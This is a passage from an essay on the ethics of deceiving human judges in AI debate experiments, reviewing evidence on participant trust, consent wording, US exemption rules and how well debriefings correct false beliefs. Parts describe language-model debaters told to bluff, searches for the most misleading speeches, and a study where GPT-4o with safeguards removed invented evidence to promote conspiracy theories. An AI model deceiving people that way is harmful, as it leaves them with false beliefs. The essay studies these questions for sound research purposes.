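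Of the participants the experimenters had deceived, 51% came back, compared with 58% of the others. The difference is not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a serious effect. Its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 19 percentage points to a rise of about 5. Deceived women were less likely to return than other women (43% versus 66%), while deceived men were more likely to return than other men (65% versus 48%). Jamison and colleagues made many such comparisons, and when they corrected for this, only the drop among women remained significant.

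The 142 people who returned played three more games. Jamison and colleagues expected the deceived participants to suspect that their new partners were computers too, and therefore to give less in a dictator game and cooperate less in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Overall, the deceived participants gave and cooperated no less than the others. The researchers also included a series of choices between safer and riskier gambles, mainly as a check, because it involved no partner and they expected no difference. But 14% of the deceived participants switched back and forth between the safe and risky options in a way that made no sense, compared with 3% of the others.

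That is nine people against two, and the difference in the full sample is not statistically significant after the same kind of correction. The nine may have stopped taking experiments seriously, as Jamison and colleagues suggest. Or more careful participants may have stayed away after the deception. Since only 55% of the original group returned, the researchers could not distinguish between the two explanations. When they discussed their results with psychologists and economists, each side thought the data supported what it already believed.

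Other studies have found less evidence that deception affects later experiments. *Much Ado About Deception* (Barrera and Simpson, 2012) tested direct and indirect exposure to deception in separate experiments and concluded that neither significantly affected the validity of later results. In *Studying deception without deceiving participants* (Alberti and Güth, 2012), some participants played the part of experimenters, who could earn more by secretly cutting another participant out of a game. Of the 51 who had the chance, 46 did so. The other players then learned that this could have happened to them and played again, with no significant change in their choices. This is a fairly weak test of the shared-pool argument, because the possible cheat was another participant and the players did not yet know whether they had been cheated.

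The largest of these studies, described in the Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive*, compared psychology, economics and online pools. Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch recruited more than 600 people from them to play games about dividing money. People who reported past experience of deception were no more suspicious than others, and suspicious people played much as trusting ones did. By the researchers' analysis, the data made it over 30 times more likely that suspicion had no effect than that it had one. But they did not deceive anyone themselves, and if the people most bothered by deception leave a pool, as some of the women in Berkeley may have done, a survey of those who remain will miss them.

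How experimenters treat people may matter more than whether they deceive them. *Exploring the Ethics and Psychological Impact of Deception in Psychological Research* compared several kinds of deception and found that misleading instructions and false feedback did not harm participants' mood or their trust in psychological researchers, but unprofessional behaviour by the experimenter did.

One lie probably has little effect on how most people play a later, unrelated game. It may have more effect on who takes part in later studies. The evidence is less clear for judge experiments, because few of these studies asked participants to decide whom to believe. Jamison and colleagues also mention older experiments in which deception changed people's later behaviour only when the second study noticeably resembled the first. If that holds for judges, a false assurance would do most harm to researchers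 running other judge experiments, who may need judges to believe a true statement, such as that exactly one debater is honest.

### Judges recruited on Prolific

Researchers can recruit judges through Prolific, a website that connects them with paid participants for online studies. Its shared pool is much larger than any university's. Suppose a researcher gives 300 judges the false assurance, and one in ten of them comes to distrust experimenters as a result. In a campus pool of 2,000 people, those 30 doubters make up 1.5%, and the researcher may well meet some of them again. In an online pool of 100,000, they make up 0.03%, so the researcher has almost no selfish reason to hold back. But a hundred such studies, each with different judges, would create 3,000 doubters.

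There is little sign so far that online pools have become especially distrustful. In the study by Krasnow and colleagues, online participants were the least likely to voice suspicion when researchers asked them directly, even though online pools usually allow deception. Some participants may have been reluctant to accuse the people paying them. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that years of deceptive online studies have already destroyed participants' trust.

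Debriefing is a more immediate problem. A judge who wants to leave a laboratory has to walk past the experimenter, but a judge at home can close the browser after reading the false assurance and never see the explanation. In *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research*, Hilbig and Thielmann examined 157 online studies of cooperation, generosity and similar behaviour, and found that 42 (27%) had deceived participants. Fourteen of the 42 reports mentioned a debriefing, but none described a way of reaching people who dropped out. When Hilbig and Thielmann wrote to the researchers, a little over half replied, and all of those confirmed that people who left early had not been debriefed.

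Researchers using Prolific could partly solve this by keeping each judge's participant number and sending the explanation through the platform to everyone who started the study. The judges would receive the message, but nobody could make them read it. Hilbig and Thielmann describe several such safeguards but would prefer that researchers stop deceiving people online.

Gneezy reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by considering how online research works. Economists can build a reputation for honesty in a physical laboratory because the same students return. Online, participants move between psychologists' and economists' studies and can't easily tell whose rules apply, so economists who follow the strict norm may get little extra trust in return. Gneezy therefore recommends a "split-personality" approach, in which economists keep the strict norm in physical laboratories but weigh benefits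 against drawbacks online. There they could adopt a weaker rule that forbids outright lies but allows some other ways of misleading participants.

Neither rule would allow the false assurance. The weaker rule would probably allow silence, and perhaps the true but misleading remark about choosing the debaters for their close reading. Gneezy would also reserve the laboratory for experiments that need careful control and run less delicate ones online. By that standard, a study that depends on judges trusting an adviser belongs in a laboratory, where the researcher would have to follow the stricter rule.

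Hersch's argument about omissions is a problem for this compromise. A judge on Prolific who feels tricked is unlikely to feel better because the experimenter's sentence was literally true. The debriefing figures also suggest that researchers should be more careful online, where they are most likely to lose touch with the people they have misled. And if Smith was right that lying to participants is immoral, the fact that psychologists do it too hardly excuses misleading them over the internet.

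The evidence on trust also makes it hard to defend different rules for online and laboratory experiments. If online participants still believe researchers after years of deceptive studies, deception may do little damage, in which case economists have less practical reason to keep the strict norm in their laboratories. Or the damage may be slow, with a good deal of trust left to protect, in which case relaxing the rule online is a mistake. Gneezy's compromise works best if online participants already distrust researchers and laboratory participants do not, and Krasnow and colleagues found no sign of that.

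Gneezy also mentions van de Ven's suggestion of an online laboratory with strict rules that every participant knows. This could be useful for judge experiments: if judges knew that the experimenter's statements were always true, a researcher could tell them that a particular adviser had been given the right answer and expect them to believe it. The laboratory would have to advertise its rules much better than the three laboratories in the survey did.

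### Getting the data without the lie

Deception lets an experimenter put people in situations that rarely arise on their own. Economists have looked for honest ways to do the same. When Charness, Samek and van de Ven asked for alternatives to undisclosed actors and computers, 28 researchers suggested the conditional information lottery, making it the most common answer. Bardsley (2001) introduced this method in *Control Without Deception*.

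The method adapts a common way of paying participants. They complete several tasks, and at the end the experimenter picks one at random and pays them according to how they did on it. Because any task might count, they have a reason to take each one seriously. In Bardsley's version, only one task describes a real situation, and only that task affects their pay. Participants know that the rest are fictitious, but they don't know which task is real.

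Suppose a participant answers K tasks, one of which is real, with each equally likely to be the real one. Let v(k, a) be what the participant earns by giving answer a to task k if that task is real. The participant's expected earnings are the sum of the K values of v(k, a), divided by K. Each answer affects only its own term, so the participant does best by answering every task as if it were real, which is what the experimenter would have lied to achieve.

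Bardsley used the method to test whether people contribute less to a shared fund when others contribute little. Joachim Weimann had studied the same question in 1994 by lying to participants about the others' contributions. Bardsley instead showed participants invented contributions that he said might be real, and he got similar results. In both experiments, participants who knew nothing about the others' contributions were at least as cooperative as those responding to high ones.

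For the theft study, a researcher who wanted judges to treat both debaters as sincere could use the lottery like this:

1. The researcher prepares debates about four fictional crimes. For one of them, the researcher finds two readers who honestly disagree about the culprit and asks each to write a case. In the other three, including the debate about the watch, one debater argues against an innocent suspect on the researcher's instructions.
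2. Above every debate the judge sees the words "Both debaters honestly believe what they argue." The instructions explain that this is true of exactly one debate, that the judge will earn £8 for a correct verdict in that debate, and that the other verdicts won't affect the judge's pay.
3. The judge reads all four and names a culprit in each, without knowing which debate is the real one.
4. The researcher reveals which debate was real, pays the judge, and gives the correct answer to all four.

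The experimenter has told the judge in the instructions that three of the four assurances are fictitious, and so has not misled the judge about the study. The judge also has a financial reason to read the case against the niece as if her accuser were sincere.

However, the arguments themselves may reveal that a debate is staged. Each debate initially has a one in four chance of being real. Suppose the judge thinks a speech as slippery as the one against the niece is five times as likely to come from a staged debate as from a real one. After reading it, the judge should put the chance that this debate is real at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 5), or about 6%. The expected reward for a correct verdict falls from £2 to 50p. Judges who notice the trick then have less reason to think hard about their answer, so some may name the niece out of carelessness, and the experimenter could mistake this for a successful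 attack.

The lottery also can't make anyone trusting. It gives judges a reason to act as if the debaters were sincere, which is enough for studying what people choose given some piece of information. Someone deciding how much to put into a shared fund, for example, can work out what to do if the others have been generous. But the lottery doesn't suit a researcher who wants to catch judges off guard, because the researcher has to tell them beforehand that most of the assurances they will read are made up.

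*Social learning in coordination games* (Eckel and Wilson, 2007) used a simpler method. Participants played a game with two stable outcomes, one of which paid everyone more but was risky to aim for unless the others did too. Before choosing, they all watched an agent play whose high or low status was based on a trivia quiz. The agent was sometimes a real player and sometimes simulated. According to Gneezy, Eckel and Wilson avoided deception by telling participants about the simulation, having them play with both real and simulated partners, and paying them only for the real one. Groups settled on the higher-paying outcome more often when the agent they watched had high status.

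The experimenter in the theft study could use this approach to avoid lying about who wrote the speeches. Instead of crediting a language model's work to two retired detectives, the experimenter could say that people wrote some of the speeches and a language model wrote others, without saying which were which. The approach helps less with the debaters' sincerity, because telling judges that some debaters believe what they argue and others are defending a side they were given amounts to a general warning.

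## The case for asking judges to agree to be misled

An experimenter who gives judges a general warning that they may be misled can also ask each judge to agree to it. On the consent-based view, a judge who knows that a debater may be defending a falsehood, and accepts the role anyway, has no grounds for complaint when the debater does so.

Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, compares deceiving someone to taking their money, which is stealing without permission but borrowing with it. Um argues that people have a right not to be deceived but can waive it. A researcher who deceives them within the limits of the waiver isn't being dishonest. Extra pay, an apology or a debriefing afterwards can't replace the waiver, because participants have already lost the chance to refuse.

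Asking each judge also identifies the few who would refuse, which a survey of other people can't do. For example, someone who was once married to a practised liar could decline to take part.

People seem to differ enough to make the question worth asking. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* reports interviews about whether researchers might deceive patients in an antidepressant trial. Only one interviewee, a psychiatrist, thought deception in research was intrinsically unethical, but the interviewees reached no consensus on any of the strategies the researchers presented.

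### Authorised deception in medicine

The proposal comes from medical ethics. In *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research* (1996), Wendler called it "second order consent", in which researchers tell people before they enrol that the study uses deception. In *Deception in the Pursuit of Science* (2004), Wendler and Franklin Miller added that researchers should not deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part, including the risks and potential benefits.

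Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, applied the idea, by then known as authorised deception, to research on why inert treatments can make patients feel better. Some of this research uses the balanced placebo design, in which two groups receive a drug and two receive a placebo. Within each pair, the researchers tell one group that it is getting the drug and the other that it is getting the placebo. Comparing people who took the same pill but heard different descriptions isolates the effect of expectation. The design requires researchers to lie to two of the four groups, whereas in an ordinary drug trial they truthfully tell everyone that they will get either the drug or the placebo.

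A judge experiment could copy this design. Half the judges would read an honest case against the gardener, and the other half would read the misleading case against the niece. Within each half, the experimenter would tell some judges that the writer was sincere and others that the writer had been given an innocent suspect to accuse. The results would separate the effect of the argument from the effect of trusting its author. The experimenter would again lie to two of the four groups.

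Miller and colleagues think that the American Psychological Association's conditions aren't enough to justify such lies. A psychologist who hides the use of deception prevents people from deciding whether to join deceptive research. Debriefing may reduce the harm, but it doesn't cancel the violation, just as someone who pays damages for negligence has still infringed another person's rights.

Their model consent form therefore states that the investigators have intentionally misdescribed parts of the study because they need to do so to get valid results. It also says that an independent ethics committee has found the description of the major risks and benefits accurate, and that the investigator will explain the rest afterwards. The committee must still find the deception necessary and the study valuable enough to justify it, so authorised deception keeps all the psychologists' safeguards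 and adds a further condition.

Even this may not be enough where the participant already relies on the person doing the deceiving. In one study of pain relief, researchers told 13 women with irritable bowel syndrome that they were testing four drugs of proven effect, when two were placebos. The gastroenterologist who ran the study was the women's regular doctor. Miller and colleagues doubt that any safeguards could make this acceptable, and suggest that another clinician could have run it. The same worry would arise if a company tested misleading arguments on customers who already took advice from its chatbot.

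### The American exemption

The federal exemption for brief, harmless behavioural studies gives researchers a practical reason to ask judges to agree to be misled. A study that deceives participants about its nature or purposes keeps the exemption only if they first agree to take part, knowing that they "will be unaware of or misled regarding" these matters. The Code of Federal Regulations lists playing an online game and solving puzzles as harmless activities, and a debate about a stolen watch resembles them.

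In July 2017 a committee that advises the US Department of Health and Human Services approved guidance on the exemption. According to the guidance, review adds little when the risk is low and people have agreed in advance. The intervention should last between a few minutes and a few hours, all on one day, so a programme in which judges practise for months would not qualify.

Two of the committee's examples show how far agreement helps. In one, restaurant customers agree to fill in a survey after their meal. The researchers don't mention that the survey is about tipping policy, or that they have randomly assigned some customers to see a suggested service charge, but they do say that they will reveal some aspects of the research only at the end. The committee treats this as deception the customers have agreed to, and considers the study exempt. It evidently counts withholding information as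 deception, so an experimenter who stays silent in the theft study would probably need the judges' agreement too.

In the other example, students use a simulated dating app, where a member of the research team eventually rejects each of them. They also know that the researchers are withholding some of the study's goals and methods, but the committee would not exempt the study, because many of them would probably feel ashamed or humiliated, even after learning the truth. Judges can also feel foolish when they discover that they accused an innocent woman. The committee accepts mild, passing discomfort such as anxiety about performance, but it would not exempt a study designed to embarrass judges about their mistakes, even if they had signed an agreement to be misled.

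It is less clear whether the clause covers a false argument about the question. The clause concerns the nature or purposes of the research, but the niece's accuser misleads the judge about a watch. If the experimenter has explained that one debater is defending an innocent suspect, the judge understands the study's nature and purposes, so the clause does not seem to apply. The study could then be exempt without an agreement to be misled, provided it met the other conditions.

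Another of the committee's examples supports this reading. Business students browse a website and then try to solve a word puzzle that has no solution, while the researchers time how long they persist. The students presumably assume the puzzle can be solved. Yet the committee considers the study exempt as long as the students agree to take part and the data are anonymous, and it doesn't mention deception. It may have overlooked the point, but its answer suggests that a task can give participants a false impression without deceiving them about the research.

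Universities may apply a broader definition. William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* defines deception as misleading participants about "some aspects of the research", and gives the example of people who think they are competing against another participant when they are playing against a computer. A board using this definition could reasonably count the debaters' speeches as an aspect of the research.

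Which reading of the clause is better probably depends on what the judge thinks the task is. A judge who expects to weigh two honest opinions, when the task is to resist a deliberate attempt at persuasion, has misunderstood the nature of the research. The clause could therefore apply to a speech if the judge was not told this, even if it would not apply to the same speech after full disclosure. A researcher who is unsure can ask judges to agree to be misled in either case, since asking takes only one sentence.

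A study can still lose its exemption because of a false argument that falls outside the clause. If the debate were about vaccines, a board might think the argument was likely to have a significant and lasting harmful effect on judges who believed the wrong side.

### Whose lie it is

Economists who forbid experimenters to lie still accept experiments in which one participant deceives another. In a well-known example from 2005, Uri Gneezy was able to study lying without lying to anyone himself. Only the first player knew how much each of two options would pay. That player told the second which option would earn the second player more, and could lie about it. Players lied more often when they stood to gain more, and less often when the lie would cost the other player more.

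An AI debater resembles Gneezy's first player in some ways. The experimenter gives it a role and an aim, but the system produces the words, so in a live debate the experimenter doesn't know beforehand whether the niece's accuser will bring up her debts or her walk in the garden. Everything the experimenter tells the judge can be true, so a judge who later learns that the debater was bluffing has no new reason to distrust experimenters' instructions. Protecting that trust is the main practical purpose of the economists' rule.

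But Gneezy's players could have told the truth, while the niece's accuser had no such choice, which makes it more like a confederate, or scripted actor. A human confederate shares responsibility for the deception and may be troubled by it, like the one Um cites who remained "doubtful and guilty" about taking part in a deceptive experiment. When the debater is a language model acting on the experimenter's instructions, no second person shares the responsibility.

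The resemblance to a script is even closer if the researcher searches for strong attacks. Suppose the researcher has a model write a thousand speeches against the niece, tries them on a pilot group and shows the ten most misleading to the real judges. The researcher then knows exactly what the judges will read, and chose it because it misled the pilot group.

Alberti and Güth saw a similar difficulty even with human participants. They compared an experimenter who leaves the deceiving to participants with an employer who leaves a subcontractor to pay unfair wages, an analogy they credited to Gneezy. In their own experiment the payments encouraged cheating, since a participant playing the experimenter earned €5 by being honest and at least €10 by cheating. Alberti and Güth concluded that a ban on deception should bind everyone involved, not just the experimenter. If an experimenter bears some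 responsibility for lies that the payments encouraged, the case for responsibility is stronger when the experimenter ordered the lie.

The answer therefore depends on how the experiment assigns the sides. In debate as Irving and colleagues first proposed it, each system picks its own answer and learns from the judge's verdicts. A falsehood that results is closer to a player's lie in Gneezy's game, although the researchers designed the reward. If a test assigns one debater to argue that an innocent suspect is guilty, the experimenter chose the falsehood and should be held responsible for it.

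An experimenter who instructs a model to bluff doesn't necessarily wrong a judge who knew about the bluffing. Whose lie it is matters much less once the judge has agreed to be misled. It matters most when the experimenter hasn't told the judge about the bluffing, because the experimenter might then claim that only the model said anything false. That is a poor excuse, since the experimenter gave the model its instructions.

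### Two consent sentences

Um considers asking for consent one of the most promising ways to avoid dishonesty, but finds the medical ethicists' wording too general, because people told only that researchers have misdescribed "certain aspects" of a study don't know enough about what they are agreeing to. Um suggests two remedies.

Researchers can list the possibilities without revealing which is real, as when they say that a pill is either an active drug or sugar. This suits consultancy very well, because the experimenter can truthfully say, "We tossed a coin to decide whether your adviser would accuse the thief or an innocent suspect," and the judge still doesn't know whether to believe the adviser.

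The other remedy is to tell judges what they may be deceived about and promise them honesty about everything else. Poker players, for example, accept that their opponents will mislead them about the cards they hold, but not that someone will hide an extra card up a sleeve.

Suppose the experimenter in the theft study wants to give judges the false assurance as well as the misleading argument. A consent form might contain this sentence:

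> "Some of the information in this study may be incomplete or inaccurate."

Or it might contain this one:

> "We will tell you something false about the debaters, and at least one of them will try to make you accuse an innocent person. But everything we say about your pay, the risks and how we will use your answers is true, and we will correct every falsehood before you leave."

The shorter sentence is too vague. A judge could take it for a routine disclaimer about mistakes in the materials. It doesn't say that anyone intends to mislead, so people who hate manipulation would have no reason to leave. It also sets no limits, so an experimenter who lied about the pay could claim the judge had agreed to that too.

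Researchers have used very similar wording. Miller and colleagues criticise a study of the stimulant dexamfetamine whose consent form said that some information "may be inaccurate", when the design required the researchers to lie to some participants. Miller's group would have told participants that the researchers were going to mislead or deceive some of them. *Mental Training for Better Achievement*, a study of how expectations affect mental performance, describes its method as authorised deception. The researchers warned participants only that they might be "incompletely informed", but told some who received the real training that they were in the control group.

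The judge learns from the longer sentence who will mislead them and about what. It uses "will", as the federal clause does. It also leaves the test intact in one important respect, because the judge doesn't learn which debater has the innocent suspect or which of the experimenter's statements is false. The warning may still change how the judge reads the arguments. An experimenter who doesn't need the false assurance can delete the opening words about the debaters and then has no falsehood of their own to disclose.

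The legal standard seems to be lower than the ethical one. In the HHS example, restaurant customers were told only that some aspects of the research would stay hidden until the end, and that satisfied the committee. The same notice might secure an exemption for the theft study, but judges wouldn't learn from it that the experimenter planned to lie to them.

### What agreement leaves unsettled

A judge may agree to be misled because they don't expect it to work. Someone who thinks only gullible people fall for bad arguments might readily sign the longer sentence and then accuse the niece with complete confidence. It is doubtful whether people can consent to an influence if they badly misjudge its strength.

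*Justifying Deception in Social Science Research*, by Clarke, offers a partial reply. Clarke imagines a trusted relative, Aunt Mabel, who learns every detail of the study, including the deception, and then advises the participant whether to join. The participant doesn't know what the deception is, but can rationally rely on someone who does, much as shoppers rely on a food regulator without understanding the ingredients. Clarke calls this indirect consent. Since few people have an Aunt Mabel, Clarke suggests ethics committees could advise participants instead of deciding for them, though a committee can't know each person as well as a relative does.

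Aunt Mabel might also misjudge the argument, because she would already know that the gardener did it and might find the case against the niece weak. Results from earlier judges would be a better guide. The experimenter could tell new judges, for example, that 40 of the last 100 people named the wrong suspect even though they expected to be misled. Some would still assume that they would be among the other 60, but patients make similar assumptions about the risks of surgery, and we don't usually say that their consent is worthless. The objection is stronger when a mistake would harm the judge, as it might in a debate about medicine.

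People may also agree without knowing a fact that would have changed their minds. Wilson (2014), in *Counterfactual Consent and the Use of Deception in Research*, discusses Herrera's argument that people keep their autonomy if they consent knowing that their information is incomplete. Wilson thinks this is a step in the right direction, but would be more suspicious of deception that hides facts that would have made the person refuse. In Wilson's example, a colleague asks to put your photograph "on the website", and you agree, not realising that the colleague means a site unrelated to work.

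Something similar could easily happen to a judge. Researchers might use the verdicts in the theft study to train a model to write more misleading speeches. A judge who was willing to be misled about a watch might have refused to help train such a model. The longer sentence promises the truth about how the researchers will use the answers, so they would have to disclose the plan.

Another worry is that students will learn to skip the warning about deception if every consent form at their university contains the same one. *Deceiving subjects* reports that when a University of Utah board considered such a warning, a researcher named Rhodewalt complained that researchers would have to announce the deception and then invite only people who didn't mind being deceived. Supporters of authorised deception could accept that description, since the point of asking is to let people who mind stay away.

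Asking judges to agree to be misled could leave researchers with fewer and less typical judges. Miller and colleagues mention one clinical study in which telling patients that researchers were withholding details of its purpose made no substantial difference to enrolment, but they want more evidence. They add that many refusals would cast doubt on deceiving people without asking. Some judges may skip over the line about being misled, so the experimenter can ask judges to say in their own words what they have agreed to. Anyone who can't hasn't really agreed, and the experimenter can explain again or send them home with their pay.

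Agreement also doesn't remove a false belief, even if it means the researcher hasn't wronged the judge by causing it. A judge who consents to a misleading debate about vaccines may still leave with a mistaken view of their safety. Miller and colleagues accept this, which is why they require a debriefing even when participants have authorised the deception.

A judge's consent to be misled doesn't cover anyone else. The judge might repeat the false claim to a sister who is deciding whether to vaccinate her child, and the sister never agreed to be misled. When the question is about the real world, the case for consent therefore depends on whether the experimenter can correct the judge's belief before the judge passes it on.

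## Whether false beliefs outlast the debriefing

Experimenters can easily debrief judges before they go home, but it is harder to tell whether the debriefing has worked. Someone who has just read that a claim is false will usually say so when asked, but may still lean towards believing it a week later. Psychology's safeguards and authorised deception both rely on debriefing to repair the false beliefs a study creates. If debriefings often fail, a misleading debate about vaccines is hard to justify under either approach.

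### Why a retracted falsehood can persist

People can keep a belief after learning that someone made up the evidence for it. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) showed this in two experiments with 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates. As Anderson, Lepper and Ross describe the task, participants tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fakes, supposedly as a test of their social sensitivity. The experimenters told them they had done well or badly, then later explained that these results had been assigned at random. The participants' impressions of their own ability survived the explanation to a substantial degree. So did the impressions of other students who had watched and overheard the session.

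Belief perseverance, as psychologists call this, may happen because people explain results to themselves. A student who hears that she did well may remember that friends often confide in her, and that memory remains true after the experimenter withdraws the score. Similarly, a judge who has accepted that the niece took the watch may decide that she sounded evasive at dinner, and the experimenter can't retract this thought without knowing about it. Ross and colleagues had more success with a "process" debriefing, which told participants about perseverance itself and generally removed the false impressions they had formed of themselves.

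A false detail in a story can also affect people's inferences after they have read that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) repeated a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert with 44 French speakers, who read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One group read that a closet had held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and several messages later that police said it had been empty. The other group read only that it was empty. Both groups then divided points among possible answers to questions such as where the explosions had probably happened. As in 1994, people who had read about the paint and gas gave more weight than the other group to explanations involving those materials.

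One explanation is that the falsehood stays in memory alongside the correction. A reminder of the fire can bring the gas cylinders to mind automatically, while the reader has to make an effort to recall the empty closet. In the original experiment the two groups remembered the text about equally well, so they differed in how they used what they remembered. A judge who correctly answers "Who took the watch?" after a debriefing might therefore still hesitate to trust the niece with a key.

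Judges may also doubt the debriefing. In *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus (2021) mention an old worry that someone who has just learned the experimenter lied may take the explanation for another trick. The false assurance gives a judge this reason for doubt. A judge has much less reason for doubt after full disclosure, because only the niece's accuser tried to mislead anyone.

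Some judges will remember a false claim without believing it. In *Unringing the bell*, Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) told 123 adults an invented story about getting lost in a shopping centre at the age of five, using details from a relative. Before the debriefing, 14% said they remembered the event and another 52% believed it had happened without remembering it. The share reporting a belief fell to 7% straight after the debriefing, and was 8% among the 101 people who answered a survey three days later. Most of the people who still had a memory no longer believed in it. This is reassuring, since there is good evidence that beliefs guide behaviour more than memories do. However, in an earlier study by Oeberst and colleagues, which used three interviews and sometimes very strong suggestion, about a quarter of participants still accepted or remembered an invented event a year later. (A few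 of the stubborn believers in such studies may be right, because many children really do get lost.)

### Naming the falsehood

The clearest evidence on what makes a debriefing work comes from an experiment by Greenspan and Loftus. Students watched a video of a thief taking a wallet from a man's bag, then answered questions which implied that the thief had taken a camera and that a woman's grey jacket was red. The researchers randomly assigned 439 students to a typical debriefing, an enhanced one or none. In the enhanced debriefing, they explained how memory errors arise and told students that the camera detail was false, but deliberately said nothing specific about the jacket. About eight days later, the students took the memory test again. The table shows how many of the students who first gave each false answer repeated it.

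| False detail | No debriefing | Typical debriefing | Enhanced debriefing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The thief took a camera (named in the enhanced debriefing) | 76% | 65% | 18% |
| The woman's jacket was red (never named) | 77% | 78% | 74% |

The two rows are directly comparable because the same students received the same explanation and waited the same time. They gave up the error that the researchers had named but mostly kept the other one. The remaining 18% may overstate how many still believed in the camera, because the test offered only three answers and 10% of the students who had not fallen for the camera the first time chose it the second time.

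Debriefing trials with news stories support the same conclusion. *Debriefings in Misinformation Research Should Include Fact-Checks to Reduce False Beliefs* reports an experiment with 896 people in the United States, who received no debriefing, a standard one, or a specific one with fact-checks and links to sources. Only the specific debriefing significantly reduced belief in the false stories. The standard debriefing slightly reduced belief in true ones. An experimenter who tells judges only that "some of the arguments were misleading" could similarly leave them doubting the case against the gardener.

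The explanation also needs some detail. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation*, Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a co-author of a meta-analysis of corrections, says that it is largely ineffective to state that a claim is false or to explain why only briefly. For the theft study, "the niece is innocent" would be a poor debriefing. A better one would say that the gardener took the watch and that the niece changed her shoes before dinner, so the soil on the carpet can't have come from her afternoon walk.

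### Political beliefs

Corrections that work for a stolen wallet may not work for a subject people already have views about. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) repeated two published experiments, on COVID-19 vaccines and on election fraud, with 1,827 participants. One group read misinformation and then answered questions about their beliefs. A second group read it and received a standard debriefing before answering, and a third read something harmless.

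Vaccine hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points higher among people who had just read the misinformation than among those who had read harmless material. Among people who were debriefed before their hesitancy was measured, it was still 8.4 points higher. The 5.9-point difference is not statistically significant, and its standard error is 3.6 points, so the debriefing may have done nothing or may have removed as much as 13 points. The remaining effect of 8.4 points has a standard error of 2.9 and is unlikely to be chance. The election story had no overall effect, but on several measures it still affected Republicans after the debriefing.

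When Clayton and colleagues tried the same design on 1,739 people with myths that had no political content, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres, standard debriefings worked much more consistently. They think this is because few people hold strong prior beliefs about these subjects. Judges in the theft study have no prior opinion about the niece either, so they should be fairly easy to correct. But judges may already hold strong beliefs about vaccines, so success in correcting them about the watch would be weak evidence that the same debriefing is safe to use after a vaccine debate.

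In one trial, explaining the deception sooner helped Democrats but had no reliable effect on the sample as a whole. The researchers then tried a corrective debriefing, which rebuts each falsehood. Immediately after answering the main questions, participants read a full fact-check and had to click a button affirming that they knew they had seen false information for research. In two experiments, with 2,789 and 1,983 people, this made their beliefs more accurate by over two points on a seven-point scale. The standard debriefing had no discernible effect.

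Some of that very large improvement may be politeness, since a person who has just affirmed that a claim is false would look foolish endorsing it a minute later. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people sincerely changed their minds or for how long. They also can't say how much the fact-check and the button each contributed, because they tested the two together. The button also needs careful wording. One group had to affirm that there was no evidence that a Chinese laboratory had created COVID-19, but the virus's origin is still in dispute. An experimenter who overstates a correction may replace one unsupported belief with another.

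### A week later, and six months later

*Debriefing works* (Greene and Murphy, 2023) has a more optimistic title than its findings on vaccine hesitancy support. In May 2020, Greene and Murphy showed readers of an Irish news site six stories about COVID-19, two of them invented. One of the two described a leaked report that a drug company was ignoring complications from its vaccine. In the debriefing, the researchers showed each invented story again, said they had made it up, and gave accurate information on the subject.

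The researchers analysed answers that 1,547 people gave a week later. Participants had originally rated the truthfulness of the invented stories at 28.9 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. They now rated the invented stories they had seen before at 18.9 and invented stories that were new to them at 22.1, so they found the retracted stories slightly less believable than new ones. People who had read the vaccine story in the first session were no less willing to be vaccinated than people who had not.

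Some errors persisted. About 7% of those who had seen the vaccine story in the first session said they remembered its events from somewhere other than the study, compared with 2% of those seeing it for the first time. Belief in a story linking a contact-tracing app to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was harder to correct, and 22% of participants still held it after a second debriefing at the end of the follow-up. The story may have seemed more plausible than the others or fitted what people already thought about privacy.

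Greene and Murphy reached a different conclusion from Clayton's group partly because they made a different comparison. Clayton's group compared debriefed people with people who had read no misinformation. A debriefing can considerably reduce someone's false belief and still leave that person worse informed than someone who never read the misinformation. Greene and Murphy mainly compared people's later answers with their earlier ones. They debriefed everyone because they didn't want anyone to leave with false beliefs about COVID-19 during the pandemic. Without an undebriefed group, they can't say how much of the decline in belief would have happened anyway. Even participants seeing a story for the first time had already been debriefed about two others, which had probably made them warier.

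Their debriefing was also more specific than a standard one, and this probably matters more than the delay. If corrections simply wore off, a test after a week should have given worse results than a test after a few minutes. Corrections may wear off somewhat through what psychologists call the sleeper effect, in which people remember a claim but forget that it was retracted. Greene and Murphy found no sign of this in what participants said they planned to do.

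Gillian Murphy and colleagues had earlier followed people for six months after a study of invented news stories. Greene and Murphy report that those who returned were less likely to misremember a story they had seen than newcomers who had never seen it. The debriefing evidently did some good. But six months is long enough for most people to forget a short news story, and forgetting it by then doesn't help a judge who decided against a vaccine in the second week because of it.

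Drop-out makes all the delayed results look a little more reassuring than they should. Of the 4,228 people who finished the original COVID-19 study, the researchers could analyse follow-up answers from 37%. Those who gave an email address and came back may well have paid more attention to the debriefing than those who didn't. If 100 judges leave a study after a correction, 40 return, and four of the 40 still believe the false claim, the rate among those who returned is 10%. The rate among all 100 could be from 4% to 64%, depending on what the other 60 believe.

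### When an AI model misleads and another corrects

In most of these studies, participants read short, prepared texts. A language model can answer a person's particular doubts, which might make its falsehoods harder to correct. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, with 3,996 Americans in four studies. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating the chance that it was true between 25 and 75 out of 100. They then discussed it with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue for or against it, a setup close to consultancy. Participants knew they were talking to an AI model, and the consent form stated that information in the study might not be accurate.

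In Study 1, which had 1,092 participants, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed and allowed it to invent evidence. The model was about as good at misleading people as at informing them. Belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it.

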